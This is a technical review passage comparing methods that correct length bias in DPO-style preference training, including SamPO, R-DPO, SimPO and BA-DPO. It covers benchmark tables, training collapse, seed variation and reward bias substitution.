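Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B and Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and several alternatives. They list R-DPO as "length-normed DPO", although it uses a length penalty instead of normalising by length. In the table, "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and "Score" is the mean over the five benchmarks with checkable answers.

| Method | Tulu2-13B: LC | Tokens | Score | Llama3-8B: LC | Tokens | Score |
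|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.99 | 262 | 49.69 | 22.92 | 421 | 61.09 |
| DPO | 15.02 | 372 | 52.80 | 23.20 | 422 | 62.76 |
| DPO-SANorm | 14.53 | 283 | 52.40 | – | – | – |
| R-DPO | 13.40 | 250 | 52.57 | 27.44 | 377 | 61.82 |
| SimPO | 7.84 | 336 | 50.52 | 31.29 | 375 | 64.06 |
| SamPO | 17.60 | 339 | 52.99 | 32.01 | 375 | 64.18 |

SamPO has the highest win rate on both models, and it leads DPO by 2.6 points on Tulu2-13B. That lead is probably real, because it is twice the difference between two DPO runs on the same model. In Lu and colleagues' evaluation, the DPO version released by Tulu 2's developers reached 13.7% with answers of 382 tokens, 1.3 points below Lu and colleagues' own DPO run. The half-point difference between DPO and DPO-SANorm is too small to be meaningful.

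The corrections rank differently when judged by how well they keep answers at their original length. SamPO was one of the weakest by this measure on Tulu2-13B.

On Tulu2-13B, all the methods except SimPO score within 0.6 points of each other on the benchmarks. This spread is smaller than the difference between Lu and colleagues' two DPO runs on the full dataset, so the scores hardly distinguish these methods. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, SamPO beat DPO by 1.4 points, and about three-quarters of that gain came from IFEval. R-DPO scored 46.76 on IFEval, below the starting model's 49.40.

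The evidence on averaging is limited. Lu and colleagues tested the averaged variant, DPO-SANorm, only on Tulu2-13B, and they report no repeated seeds for it. They also report no DPO-SANorm run on the subset in which every chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, where plain DPO collapsed and SamPO didn't. Averaging should prevent that collapse if the shortcut through lower likelihoods caused it, but the published results don't show whether it does.

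### SimPO's uneven results

SimPO did almost as well as SamPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct but badly on Tulu2-13B. Its length-controlled win rate there was below the starting model's, and its GSM8K score fell from 40.56 to 29.57. The five-benchmark average shows little of this fall because SimPO also had the highest IFEval score of any method on that model, 47.24.

The settings may be partly responsible. Lu and colleagues gave the other methods DPO's β of 0.1, but SimPO collapsed at that value when trained for three epochs, so they trained it for one epoch with a β of 2.5. The collapse is unsurprising, because SimPO averages over tokens and so needs a much larger β than DPO. It also has no reference model to limit drift. A setting that appears to be the target margin was 1.4 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.3 for Tulu2-13B, which makes the two results harder to compare.

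Shao and colleagues offer another explanation. They found that SimPO had unexpected performance problems on data the model hadn't generated itself. This fits the Tulu2-13B result, because the responses in UltraFeedback come from other models. But it doesn't fit Llama3-8B-Instruct, which trained on the same data without trouble, or Meng and colleagues' Mistral Base model, which also improved on UltraFeedback.

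Meng and colleagues released a SimPO version of Llama3-8B-Instruct trained on the model's own responses. It had the highest length-controlled win rate in Lu and colleagues' evaluation, 43.42%, but its average over the five benchmarks was 60.53, slightly below the starting model's. Lu and colleagues call this trade-off a "seesaw". Their own run avoided it, with a win rate 12 points lower. SimPO can therefore do very well on open-ended questions, but how much performance it loses elsewhere seems to depend heavily on the data and settings.

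### Conversations and summaries

Lu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with β = 0.05 and on TL;DR with β = 0.5. Win rates are against the SFT model. "DPO + SFT" combines the DPO loss with a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses.

| Method | HH-RLHF: win rate | Tokens | TL;DR: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5% | 250 | 61.0% | 54 |
| R-DPO | 69.0% | 246 | 58.1% | 47 |
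| SimPO | 78.9% | 15 | 33.3% | 32 |
| SamPO | 82.8% | 113 | 65.7% | 70 |
| DPO + SFT | 86.1% | 41 | 45.7% | 41 |

SimPO's answers on HH-RLHF averaged 14.77 tokens. In one example, the preferred response in the dataset offers to give the user some links, while SimPO's entire answer is "Sure!". The judge still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so a high win rate doesn't rule out a degenerate model. On TL;DR, where a summary has to include the main facts, SimPO's short and sometimes ungrammatical summaries won only a third of comparisons.

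The DPO figure for HH-RLHF is just as alarming. Lu and colleagues stopped generation at 256 tokens, so an average of 250 means nearly every answer reached or came close to the limit. The model may hardly ever have ended an answer by itself, and without the limit its answers could have been far longer than the table shows.

R-DPO's average on HH-RLHF is also close to the limit, which contradicts Park and colleagues' result. They used the same base model, dataset and penalty (0.01), and R-DPO's answers stayed close to the SFT model's length. One of the two implementations may differ from the published loss. A copying error is also possible, because Lu and colleagues' table lists the same length, 246.28 tokens, for another method.

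On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were 29% longer than DPO's. This result, from the paper that introduced SamPO, matters for the later dispute over the method because it is a case in which sampling lengthened answers. The TL;DR win rates don't show which method is better. With 256 test prompts, a win rate of about 65% has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, which is more than the difference between SamPO and DPO.

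The added SFT term had mixed effects. It gave the best win rate on HH-RLHF while keeping answers fairly short, but its summaries lost more often than they won. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, it raised the benchmark average to 65.22, above SamPO's, but lowered the length-controlled win rate to 20.62%, below the starting model's. Keeping the probability of the chosen responses high seems to protect a model's basic abilities without improving its open-ended answers much.

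Lu and colleagues ran one much larger test, on a model built on Qwen1.5-72B. They trained it for one epoch on about 480,000 preference pairs, and 30 annotators marked its answers as acceptable or incorrect. The share of acceptable answers rose from 70.0% to 72.0% with DPO and to 78.2% with SamPO. On role-play, DPO lowered the share from 59.1% to 57.4%, whereas SamPO raised it to 63.6%. These results favour SamPO on quality, but Lu and colleagues give no answer lengths, so it is unclear whether the model became more verbose.

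### What happens over the course of training

Instability during a run isn't always visible in the final scores, so measurements taken during training are especially useful. Park and colleagues compared plain DPO with R-DPO over two epochs of training. Plain DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF peaked within the first tenth of an epoch.

R-DPO behaved differently. Its answers lengthened little, and its win rate improved steadily to the end. The final R-DPO model had a higher win rate than the final DPO model, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the drift. (Park and colleagues give α in this experiment as 0.1, ten times the largest value they list for HH-RLHF elsewhere, so it may be a misprint for 0.01.)

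They suggest that DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for long answers and then fails to learn subtler features of the data. The penalty removes the easy gain from length, so the rest of training improves the quality of the model's answers.

Park and colleagues' other runs are evidence against the simpler explanation that R-DPO was just learning more slowly and that DPO with a larger β would improve as steadily. With β at 0.5, plain DPO produced answers as short as R-DPO's but won significantly less often. However, the early peak they found depends on a judge that favours longer answers, and they don't report length-controlled win rates at each point.

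Lu and colleagues found that DPO models' answers on AlpacaEval 2 grew longer over three epochs of training. Updating the reference model during training, which they call iterative DPO, made this worse. Tulu2-13B's answers reached 400 tokens with iterative DPO, compared with 372 with a fixed reference. Each new reference has already drifted towards longer answers, so it limits length less than the original reference would.

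The SamPO paper describes answer length as stable under its method while the win rate rose, but Tulu2-13B's answers ended up 77 tokens longer than before training. If length was stable between epochs, most of that growth must have happened during the first one.

Two SamPO runs on Llama3-8B-Instruct, both with β at 0.1, give a rough idea of when the method's effects appear. Answers averaged 421 tokens before training, 420 after the one-epoch run and 375 after the three-epoch run. IFEval also changed little after one epoch, from 49.40 to 48.20, but was 57.03 after three. The learning rate fell at different speeds in the two runs, so the one-epoch result is not a checkpoint of the three-epoch run. Even so, a test that stopped after one epoch would have missed nearly all of SamPO's effect on length.

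### Random seeds and the choice of β

Lu and colleagues tested whether randomly sampling tokens makes SamPO's results less repeatable. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with three different seeds, using iterative SamPO, which also updates the reference model.

| Seed | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Tokens | Five-benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 35.14 | 30.68 | 377 | 65.55 |
| 123 | 34.41 | 29.70 | 372 | 65.77 |
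| 2024 | 34.01 | 29.97 | 378 | 65.57 |

The spread is about one point in win rate and six tokens in length, far smaller than the gap between SamPO and plain DPO. The sampling noise evidently averages out over a training run, as the calculation for batches of 128 pairs suggested. But the test covers only one model, which had unusually thorough prior training. Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the DPO, R-DPO or SimPO runs, so the results can't show whether SamPO varies less than those methods.

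They also ran SamPO for one epoch at five values of β:

| β | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Tokens | Five-benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.12 | 24.81 | 317 | 61.63 |
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 27.55 | 396 | 61.91 |
| 0.1 | 29.06 | 27.88 | 420 | 61.94 |
| 0.3 | 28.46 | 28.22 | 422 | 61.19 |
| 0.5 | 26.71 | 26.71 | 424 | 61.41 |

Benchmark scores stayed within 0.8 points of each other even though β varied fiftyfold, and none fell below the starting model's 61.09. Tulu 3 reports a range of 8.9 points for length-normalised DPO when β varied from 2 to 15. Those runs lasted three epochs and used different benchmarks and a model with less prior training, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

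Length and win rate depend on β much more. A β of 0.01 shortened answers by a quarter and gave the best length-controlled win rate but the worst raw one. A β of 0.3 gave the best raw win rate and left length unchanged. The best β therefore depends on whether the developer trusts the length adjustment.

A larger β is usually understood to keep the model closer to its reference. The answer lengths fit this interpretation better than Lu and colleagues' claim that a larger β means more intense training, because answers at β values of 0.3 and 0.5 are almost as long as the starting model's.

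Surprisingly, a smaller β made answers shorter here, whereas Park and colleagues found that it made them longer for plain DPO on HH-RLHF and TL;DR. Both results make sense if β controls how far the model moves, while the loss, the labels and the starting model determine the direction. Llama3-8B-Instruct already wrote long answers, and training it with SamPO on UltraFeedback shortened them. A smaller β loosens the constraint on the model, so training can shorten its answers further.

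### The comparison on MultiPref

Ferrara and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of seed variation, training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref with three seeds per method. The next table gives average answer lengths with 95% intervals, and the percentage of DPO's added length that each method removed. A negative percentage means that answers were longer than DPO's.

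| Method | 0.5B: tokens | Removed | 8B: tokens | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 384.5 ± 3.7 | – | 378.2 ± 4.7 | – |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 310.8 ± 10.3 | 77% | 317.4 ± 2.9 | 89% |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341.3 ± 8.7 | 45% | 343.9 ± 2.6 | 50% |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | 335.3 ± 7.4 | 51% | 346.9 ± 6.5 | 46% |
| SamPO | 420.9 ± 4.4 | −38% | 382.8 ± 3.1 | −7% |

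All these methods are stable in the narrow sense that repeated runs agree. With three runs, the intervals correspond to standard deviations of only about 1 to 4 tokens, so the choice of seed can't explain SamPO's extra 36 tokens on the small model. On the large model, SamPO failed to shorten answers but didn't clearly lengthen them either. The difference of about 5 tokens is within the noise, because the interval for the percentage removed runs from −16% to 2%.

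R-DPO removed the most length, but Ferrara and colleagues object that it overcorrected. They base this on the same measure as for BA-DPO, which is the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting held-out labels when one response is much longer, minus its accuracy when the lengths are similar. A positive difference means that the implicit reward tends to score longer responses higher, in line with the annotators' preference for length.

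| Method | Difference at 0.5B (points) | Difference at 8B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.6 | 9.5 |
| SamPO | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | −4.0 | −3.8 |

The negative values for R-DPO suggest that it now favours shorter responses. SamPO reduced the difference even though its answers became longer, so making the reward depend less on length for the dataset's responses doesn't guarantee shorter answers. Park and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch between the dataset's responses and a model's own.

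BA-DPO's advantage over R-DPO may lie mainly in finding the right amount of correction without a search. Ferrara and colleagues tried only two values of α. If the penalty's effects grow linearly from 0 to 0.005, the small model would have reached a difference of zero at an α of about 0.004, with answers of about 329 tokens, which is close to what BA-DPO achieved. The comparison also comes from the team that developed BA-DPO, who chose 0.005 to avoid a collapse and did not tune it for the best result.

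The 0.5B model learned little besides length from any of the losses. In a related set of runs, its accuracy on pairs of similar length was about 52% with DPO, SamPO, R-DPO and BA-DPO, barely better than guessing. The 0.5B results are therefore a good test of length control, but they are weak evidence about whether a correction preserves what a model learns about quality.

### Collapse from a penalty that is too large

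Ferrara and colleagues first tried R-DPO with α at 0.02, which they describe as the published strength. In a single run on the 0.5B model, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's length. A separate reward model scored these answers below the reference model's. On held-out pairs with a clear difference in length, the implicit reward matched the annotators' preference only 28.7% of the time. Always choosing the shorter response would match it about 27% of the time, since annotators preferred the longer one in 73% of these pairs.

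The pair weights explain how a fourfold increase in α could do this. Take pairs whose responses differ by 200 tokens, at the first training step:

| α | Weight if the longer response won | Weight if the shorter one won | Total for longer / shorter winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 to 20 |

The last column is each weight multiplied by the share of such pairs that the longer or shorter response won. At 0.005, the penalty almost exactly cancels the annotators' preference. At 0.02, the short winners have about 20 times the total weight of the long ones, so training resembles DPO on a dataset in which nearly every chosen response is shorter, the condition under which Tulu2-13B collapsed.

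A penalty of 0.02 on MultiPref is harsher than one of 0.05 on TL;DR because response lengths differ more in MultiPref. In TL;DR, the lengths of two responses typically differ by about 20 tokens, so a penalty of 0.05 shifts the total inside the loss by about 1. In MultiPref, a penalty of 0.02 shifts it by 4 when the difference is 200 tokens. Measuring the penalty in units of the typical length difference would make the setting easier to reuse on other datasets.

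This explanation is incomplete, because Liu and colleagues used an α of 0.05 on UltraFeedback, where responses are also long, and R-DPO shortened the answers of six models without a collapse. Larger models may remain stable under a stronger penalty, or the two groups may have implemented it differently.

BA-DPO has no α to choose, but it is sensitive to the learning rate. Ferrara and colleagues trained their larger models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They first tried LoRA on the 0.5B model and the data with signed names. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, BA-DPO removed 93% of the shift towards the favoured gender and 84% of the shift towards the favoured race. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, it removed only 72% and 55%.

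The bias parameter for gender ended at nearly the same value in both cases. With the higher rate, the language model had already learned some of the bias by the time the parameter reached that value. The parameter's starting value mattered much less. On MultiPref, the pooled version gave answers of 339 tokens when the parameter started at zero and 330 when it started at 0.99, the value estimated from the labels.

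Results can also vary more between seeds than they did in the main comparison. When Ferrara and colleagues repeated the length experiment on Mistral 7B, pooled BA-DPO gave answers of 355 ± 23 tokens, while the interval for DPO was ± 7. The BA-DPO interval was wider because one of its three runs lengthened answers more than the others. BA-DPO removed 48% of the added length on average, but the interval was ± 29 points, so a developer who trains only once could see a much larger or smaller reduction.

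### Why did SamPO lengthen answers on MultiPref?

Liu and colleagues found shorter answers with SamPO than with DPO on all six of their models, and Xiao and colleagues found the same on Mistral 7B, so the conflict over SamPO isn't simply between its inventors and an independent group. All of these tests used UltraFeedback, which makes the dataset the most obvious possible cause of the conflicting results, although the starting models, the amount of training and the code also differed.

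The chosen response is longer in at most 56% of UltraFeedback pairs, whereas in MultiPref the longer response wins 73% of the comparisons with a clear difference in length. SamPO equalises the token counts but does not change the labels, so it should remove less of the growth in length when the labels favour longer responses this strongly. That explains a weak correction, but not why SamPO's answers are longer than DPO's.

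One possible reason is that SamPO also loosens the constraint on drift. It leaves out many of the longer response's tokens, which tends to make the margins smaller, so pairs keep their weight for longer and the model drifts further. Consistent with this, Ferrara and colleagues measured drift per token of 0.044 with SamPO and 0.033 with DPO on the small model, and 0.022 and 0.018 on the large one. If the labels favour long answers, more drift means longer answers. On UltraFeedback, where the labels favour them less, equalising the token counts may matter more than the extra drift.

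The end token could add to the effect. Random drawing often drops the longer response's end token, so training tends to discourage stopping when the longer response wins and encourage it when the shorter one wins. These two pushes nearly cancel if the longer response wins 56% of the time. At 73%, the net push against stopping is about four times as strong as at 56%. This estimate ignores the pair weights and where each response ends, so it gives only the likely direction.

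The amount of training also differed. Lu and colleagues trained for three epochs on about 61,000 pairs, while Ferrara and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps of 32 judgments, which is about 1.15 passes through their data and roughly a sixth as many training examples in total. SamPO hardly changed Llama3-8B-Instruct's answer length in one epoch, so the shorter training could explain why the 8B model's answers didn't shrink, but it can't explain why the 0.5B model's answers clearly grew.

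The models' answers also differed in length before preference optimisation. Lu and colleagues applied SamPO directly to Llama3-8B-Instruct, whose answers averaged 421 tokens. Ferrara and colleagues first fine-tuned both of their models on the responses that most annotators had preferred, after which answers were about 300 tokens long and had more room to lengthen. They also capped prompt and response together at 1,280 tokens during training, compared with 8,192 for Lu and colleagues' larger models, and capped generation at 512 tokens, compared with Lu and colleagues' 1,024. The lower generation cap would hide some of the growth in length, so it can't have made SamPO look more verbose than it was.

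Either implementation could contain an error. The quickest check would be to run Ferrara and colleagues' code on UltraFeedback. If SamPO shortened answers relative to DPO there, the code would be an unlikely cause of the growth. A second run on MultiPref, with the end token left out of both sums, would then show how much of the growth comes from how SamPO treats the end of an answer.

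## What else changes when length is corrected?

A correction for length can make a model less accurate, more confident, or more prone to other surface habits such as formatting. The clearest evidence comes from RLHF with a separate reward model, and there is less evidence for DPO. Some questions need long answers, so a correction can also remove length that people had good reason to prefer. Preference labels alone aren't enough to determine how much of that preference is justified.

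### Some questions need long answers

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation for a five-year-old usually wants detail, whereas someone who asks what makes garlic taste spicy wants a direct answer. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), first separates length from quality and then restores as much of the length preference as suits the question.

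ALBM changes the reward model used in RLHF. Three small output layers share one language model and compute a quality score q, a length score l and a weight p that depends only on the prompt. The reward is:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y)

Training rewards correlation between l and response length, and penalises any correlation between q and length. A further term keeps the weights of the two layers orthogonal, so that they rely on different information.

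Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. They tested ALBM against an ordinary reward model and two corrections that treat all prompts alike. One balances the data so that the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter. The other, ODIN, computes separate quality and length scores like ALBM, but discards the length score. They then used each reward model to train Vicuna-7B by reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o compared the models trained with corrected rewards with the one trained on the ordinary reward.

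| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the longer response won | Errors when the shorter one won | Answer length after training | Wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

The two uniform corrections made fewer errors on pairs where the shorter response was preferred, but many more where the longer one was. ALBM lost less accuracy on pairs where the longer response was preferred. It also beat the ordinary model with shorter answers, so a judge's preference for length can't explain that result.

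Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" queries by which response had won, so the categories may reflect the answers more than the questions. The table therefore doesn't show that ALBM distinguishes questions that need detail from those that don't. A better test used four categories of Reddit questions. Bu and colleagues lengthened one response, shortened the other and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM relied on length more in the categories where people's ratings also rose with length, and it matched the human pattern more closely than ODIN did.

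ALBM's advantage over an ordinary reward model isn't consistent either. In four further tests with other datasets or base models, it was more accurate once and less accurate three times, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. It beat both uniform corrections every time, which supports the narrower claim that removing the influence of length everywhere reduces accuracy.

Like DIR, ALBM could help DPO mainly by labelling pairs. R-DPO and BA-DPO apply the same correction to every prompt.

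### What the labels can't determine

BA-DPO learns the annotators' bias τ from the labels, but Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels do not determine the overall size of this bias. Learning τ therefore does not fully remove the need to choose a correction.

Suppose two answers are identical except that one has an extra paragraph, and 73% of annotators choose the longer one. The log-odds of that choice are 1. In BA-DPO, these log-odds are the sum of the language model's own preference for the longer answer, Δ, and the annotators' bias, τ. The next table splits this sum in four ways, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers the same probability. The last column is the trained model's probability of writing the longer answer, given that it writes one of the two.

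| Model's preference Δ | Annotators' bias τ | Predicted share choosing the longer answer | Trained model writes the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 99.995% |

Every row fits the labels equally well. The first row treats the annotators' preference as pure bias, and the last treats the extra paragraph as a real improvement, as DPO does. The choice between them barely affects predictions of judgments but determines what the model writes.

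In general, starting from any best-fitting reward and set of annotator biases, we can raise every annotator's bias by a constant c and lower the reward of every response with the attribute by c without changing any predicted judgment. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that best-fitting solutions differ only by this shift and by changes that make no difference in DPO either, such as adding the same amount to both rewards in a pair.

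The proof relies on several annotators judging the same pair. The difference in reward is the same for all of them, so any change to it requires the same change in each of their biases. If shared comparisons link all the annotators, directly or through others, one constant applies to everyone. The labels therefore determine how much more one annotator favours length than another, but even more labels of the same kind would not determine how much of their shared preference is bias.

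Length complicates this because BA-DPO applies its threshold of 1.5 to each response relative to its partner, so the same response can count as long in one pair and not in another. The equivalence is exact if each response appears in only one pair. But if annotators compare responses of 100, 130 and 170 words with one another, only the 100-word and 170-word responses differ in the attribute, and no reward can reproduce that pattern. The labels could then determine c, but only because of where the threshold lies.

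### Two ways to fix the constant

By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference model's rate. Training starts from the reference model with every bias at zero, and the bias parameters have a much higher learning rate than the language model, so they absorb most of the shared preference before the language model can learn it. But the loss doesn't require this outcome, and on MultiPref, BA-DPO still left about half of DPO's extra length. If the reference model already writes too much, the trained model would too.

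The alternative is to state a target. If a model shows an attribute at rate p and the developer wants rate t, its reward for the attribute must change by:

c = β · [log(t / (1 − t)) − log(p / (1 − p))]

In the experiment with signed responses, the 8B model chose a woman's name 96.7% of the time after DPO. With β at 0.1, lowering this to 50% requires a c of −0.34.

Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the 0.5B DPO model. It answered 3,000 new prompts, and they swapped the names in its signatures to create pairs that differed in only one attribute. They then trained on each pair in both orders, with a fixed offset in the loss and no annotators. The calculated offset achieved about two-thirds of the intended shift. After calibration, the rate of the favoured gender fell from 96% to 50% and that of the favoured race from 99% to 47%, averaged over three runs. Answer length and the judge's scores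 stayed within the normal variation between runs.

Half is a natural target for names, but length has no equivalent, so Ferrara and colleagues consider the reference model the only sensible anchor. However, the average length of that model's responses depends on its earlier training and may not match what users want. Setting a target length would make the choice explicit, but a single number wouldn't account for the differences between questions that Bu and colleagues describe. Another option, which Ferrara and colleagues leave to future work, is to set the constant using judgments from annotators known to be unbiased, but it isn't obvious who would count as unbiased about length.

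The held-out measure that made R-DPO appear to overcorrect on MultiPref has the same limit. It uses the same annotators' labels, so it can show whether a model shares their preference for length, but not whether that preference is justified.

### Bias substitution

Penalising length may also push a model towards another feature that raises the reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. For example, a reward model might score both long answers and confident ones highly. If length is then penalised, sounding more confident becomes a relatively easy way to raise the reward.

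The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each prompt. The reward was a separate model's score minus a penalty of λ for every 100 tokens. The experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback and four random seeds for each λ.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
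|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's levels without the penalty, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

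It is less certain that confidence replaced length as a way to earn reward. Confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. The length penalty alone could explain both changes, since a shorter answer may leave out text that helps the model recall a fact, and dropping a hedge saves tokens. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters would need a reward whose bias towards confidence they could switch off.

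Lamparth and colleagues define the possible outcomes by what happens to true quality and to other unwanted features. They prove that test scores on a fixed set of responses aren't enough to tell these outcomes apart, even if the true quality of every response is known. The proof uses a simplified model where the learned reward favours quality, length and confidence, and the correction deletes the length term. If that term had raised average length by one standard deviation, deleting it changes the average of every other feature by minus that feature's correlation with length in the reference model's answers. The correlations below are invented.

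| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Only the reference model differs between the four rows. The reward, the correction and the test responses are the same, so any benchmark on those responses gives the same score. The reward's weight on confidence also stays the same, and confidence changes only because it is correlated with length. The definition counts a change in either direction, so a correction that reduced false confidence would also count as redirecting the bias.

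Published corrections also perform differently in tests than in use. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. They applied it to five reward models under best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. On AlpacaEval, with all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

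But best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation became negative for the four strongest reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, it ended up positive for all five reward models. Length-controlled win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case.

Length may also be linked to other features, such as sycophancy. Eight models gave 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong according to other users. The responses that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although the GRPO experiment found no such effect.

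All of these training and selection experiments use explicit reward models. Lamparth and colleagues extend the theory to DPO's implicit rewards, but their main experiments do not include a DPO run. The theory shows that substitution can happen under DPO, but not how often it does.

### Formatting under DPO

Ferrara and colleagues looked for a shift towards Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. MultiPref's annotators favoured formatted responses (log-odds of 0.98) about as strongly as long ones (0.99). But only 26% of judgments compared a formatted response with an unformatted one, while 59% compared responses that clearly differed in length.

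They measured formatting in the models already trained with R-DPO and SamPO, and trained again with BA-DPO, using formatting as the declared attribute. The gap in the next table is the same held-out measure used for length, applied to pairs in which only one response has Markdown.

| Method | 0.5B: answers with Markdown | Gap (points) | 8B: answers with Markdown | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
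| Reference model | 58.3% | – | 56.0% | – |
| DPO | 61.8 ± 5.3% | 6.6 ± 2.5 | 56.7 ± 3.4% | 6.7 ± 1.6 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 59.2 ± 2.7% | 0.4 ± 1.3 | 53.6 ± 1.8% | 3.3 ± 3.3 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 63.4 ± 0.3% | −3.9 ± 3.9 | 56.8 ± 4.1% | −3.1 ± 2.9 |
| SamPO | 63.6 ± 4.9% | 5.3 ± 2.4 | 56.9 ± 1.3% | 4.0 ± 0.7 |

DPO hardly changed how often the models used Markdown, so a correction's effect would be hard to detect in these rates. SamPO's gap stayed near DPO's on the small model and was somewhat smaller on the large one. Because SamPO didn't shorten answers on this dataset, the remaining gap is a bias it left in place rather than one that shifted from length to formatting.

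The argument that formatting substitutes for length rests on R-DPO at the stronger setting of 0.02, which sharply shortened the 0.5B model's answers, to 138 tokens. Markdown appeared in 70% of those answers, compared with 62% for DPO in the same runs. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the pressure on length had shifted to formatting.

That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single run in which the model collapsed. The rate was also adjusted to match the reference model's distribution of lengths. The collapsed model wrote few long answers, so the adjusted figure depends heavily on those few. At the milder setting of 0.005, R-DPO still removed most of DPO's extra length on the small model, without a clear rise in Markdown.

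The milder penalty even turned the formatting gap negative. This may be because formatted responses tend to be longer, so a length penalty also lowers their reward. But R-DPO's own answers contained no less Markdown than DPO's, so here too the reward on the dataset's responses poorly predicted what the model wrote.

A run with signed responses shows more clearly how one bias can interfere with correcting another. The simulated annotators favoured both women's names and names associated with Black Americans. When Ferrara and colleagues declared both attributes, BA-DPO removed 89% of the shift towards women's names. When they declared only gender, it removed 28%, and the model still put 98.6% of its probability on names associated with Black Americans. The model especially favoured the names of Black women, so the uncorrected racial preference restored much of the preference for women's names.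 Length and formatting could interact in the same way if they often occur together, and BA-DPO can include both attributes at once.

### Tests that could detect a shift

Detecting substitution requires comparing answers from models trained with and without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to separate the four outcomes if the test measures true quality and every unwanted feature. In practice, they recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two reference models of different origins. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

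They also recommend reporting the scale of the reward, because multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. This also matters for DPO, because averaging and sampling both change the size of the margin. A change in formatting could therefore come from looser control over drift rather than from the length correction. Runs at several values of β would help to separate these two causes.

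Quality is hard to measure independently of length. Ferrara and colleagues removed Markdown from all answers before a reward model scored them, but length can't be edited out in the same way. On the 8B model, the ranking by score almost exactly matched the ranking by answer length, with scores rising from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for SamPO. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for a preference for longer answers but doesn't measure changes in other features.

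Questions with checkable answers avoid the judge's bias, but the model should have to answer some of them in its own words. In the GRPO experiment, a test with only multiple-choice questions would have missed the 15-point fall in accuracy.

The sampling method can also create an apparent bias. In the experiment with names, the 0.5B reference model gave the two racial groups nearly equal probability, yet 79% of its sampled signatures had a name associated with Black Americans. Many of those names start with the same few tokens, which the sampling method favoured. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this error when the feature is a single choice, such as a name.

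A model's average response length can also stay the same while its answers become too long for simple questions and too short for complex ones. Evaluators could check for this by sorting prompts according to how much detail they need, before seeing which responses the annotators preferred.
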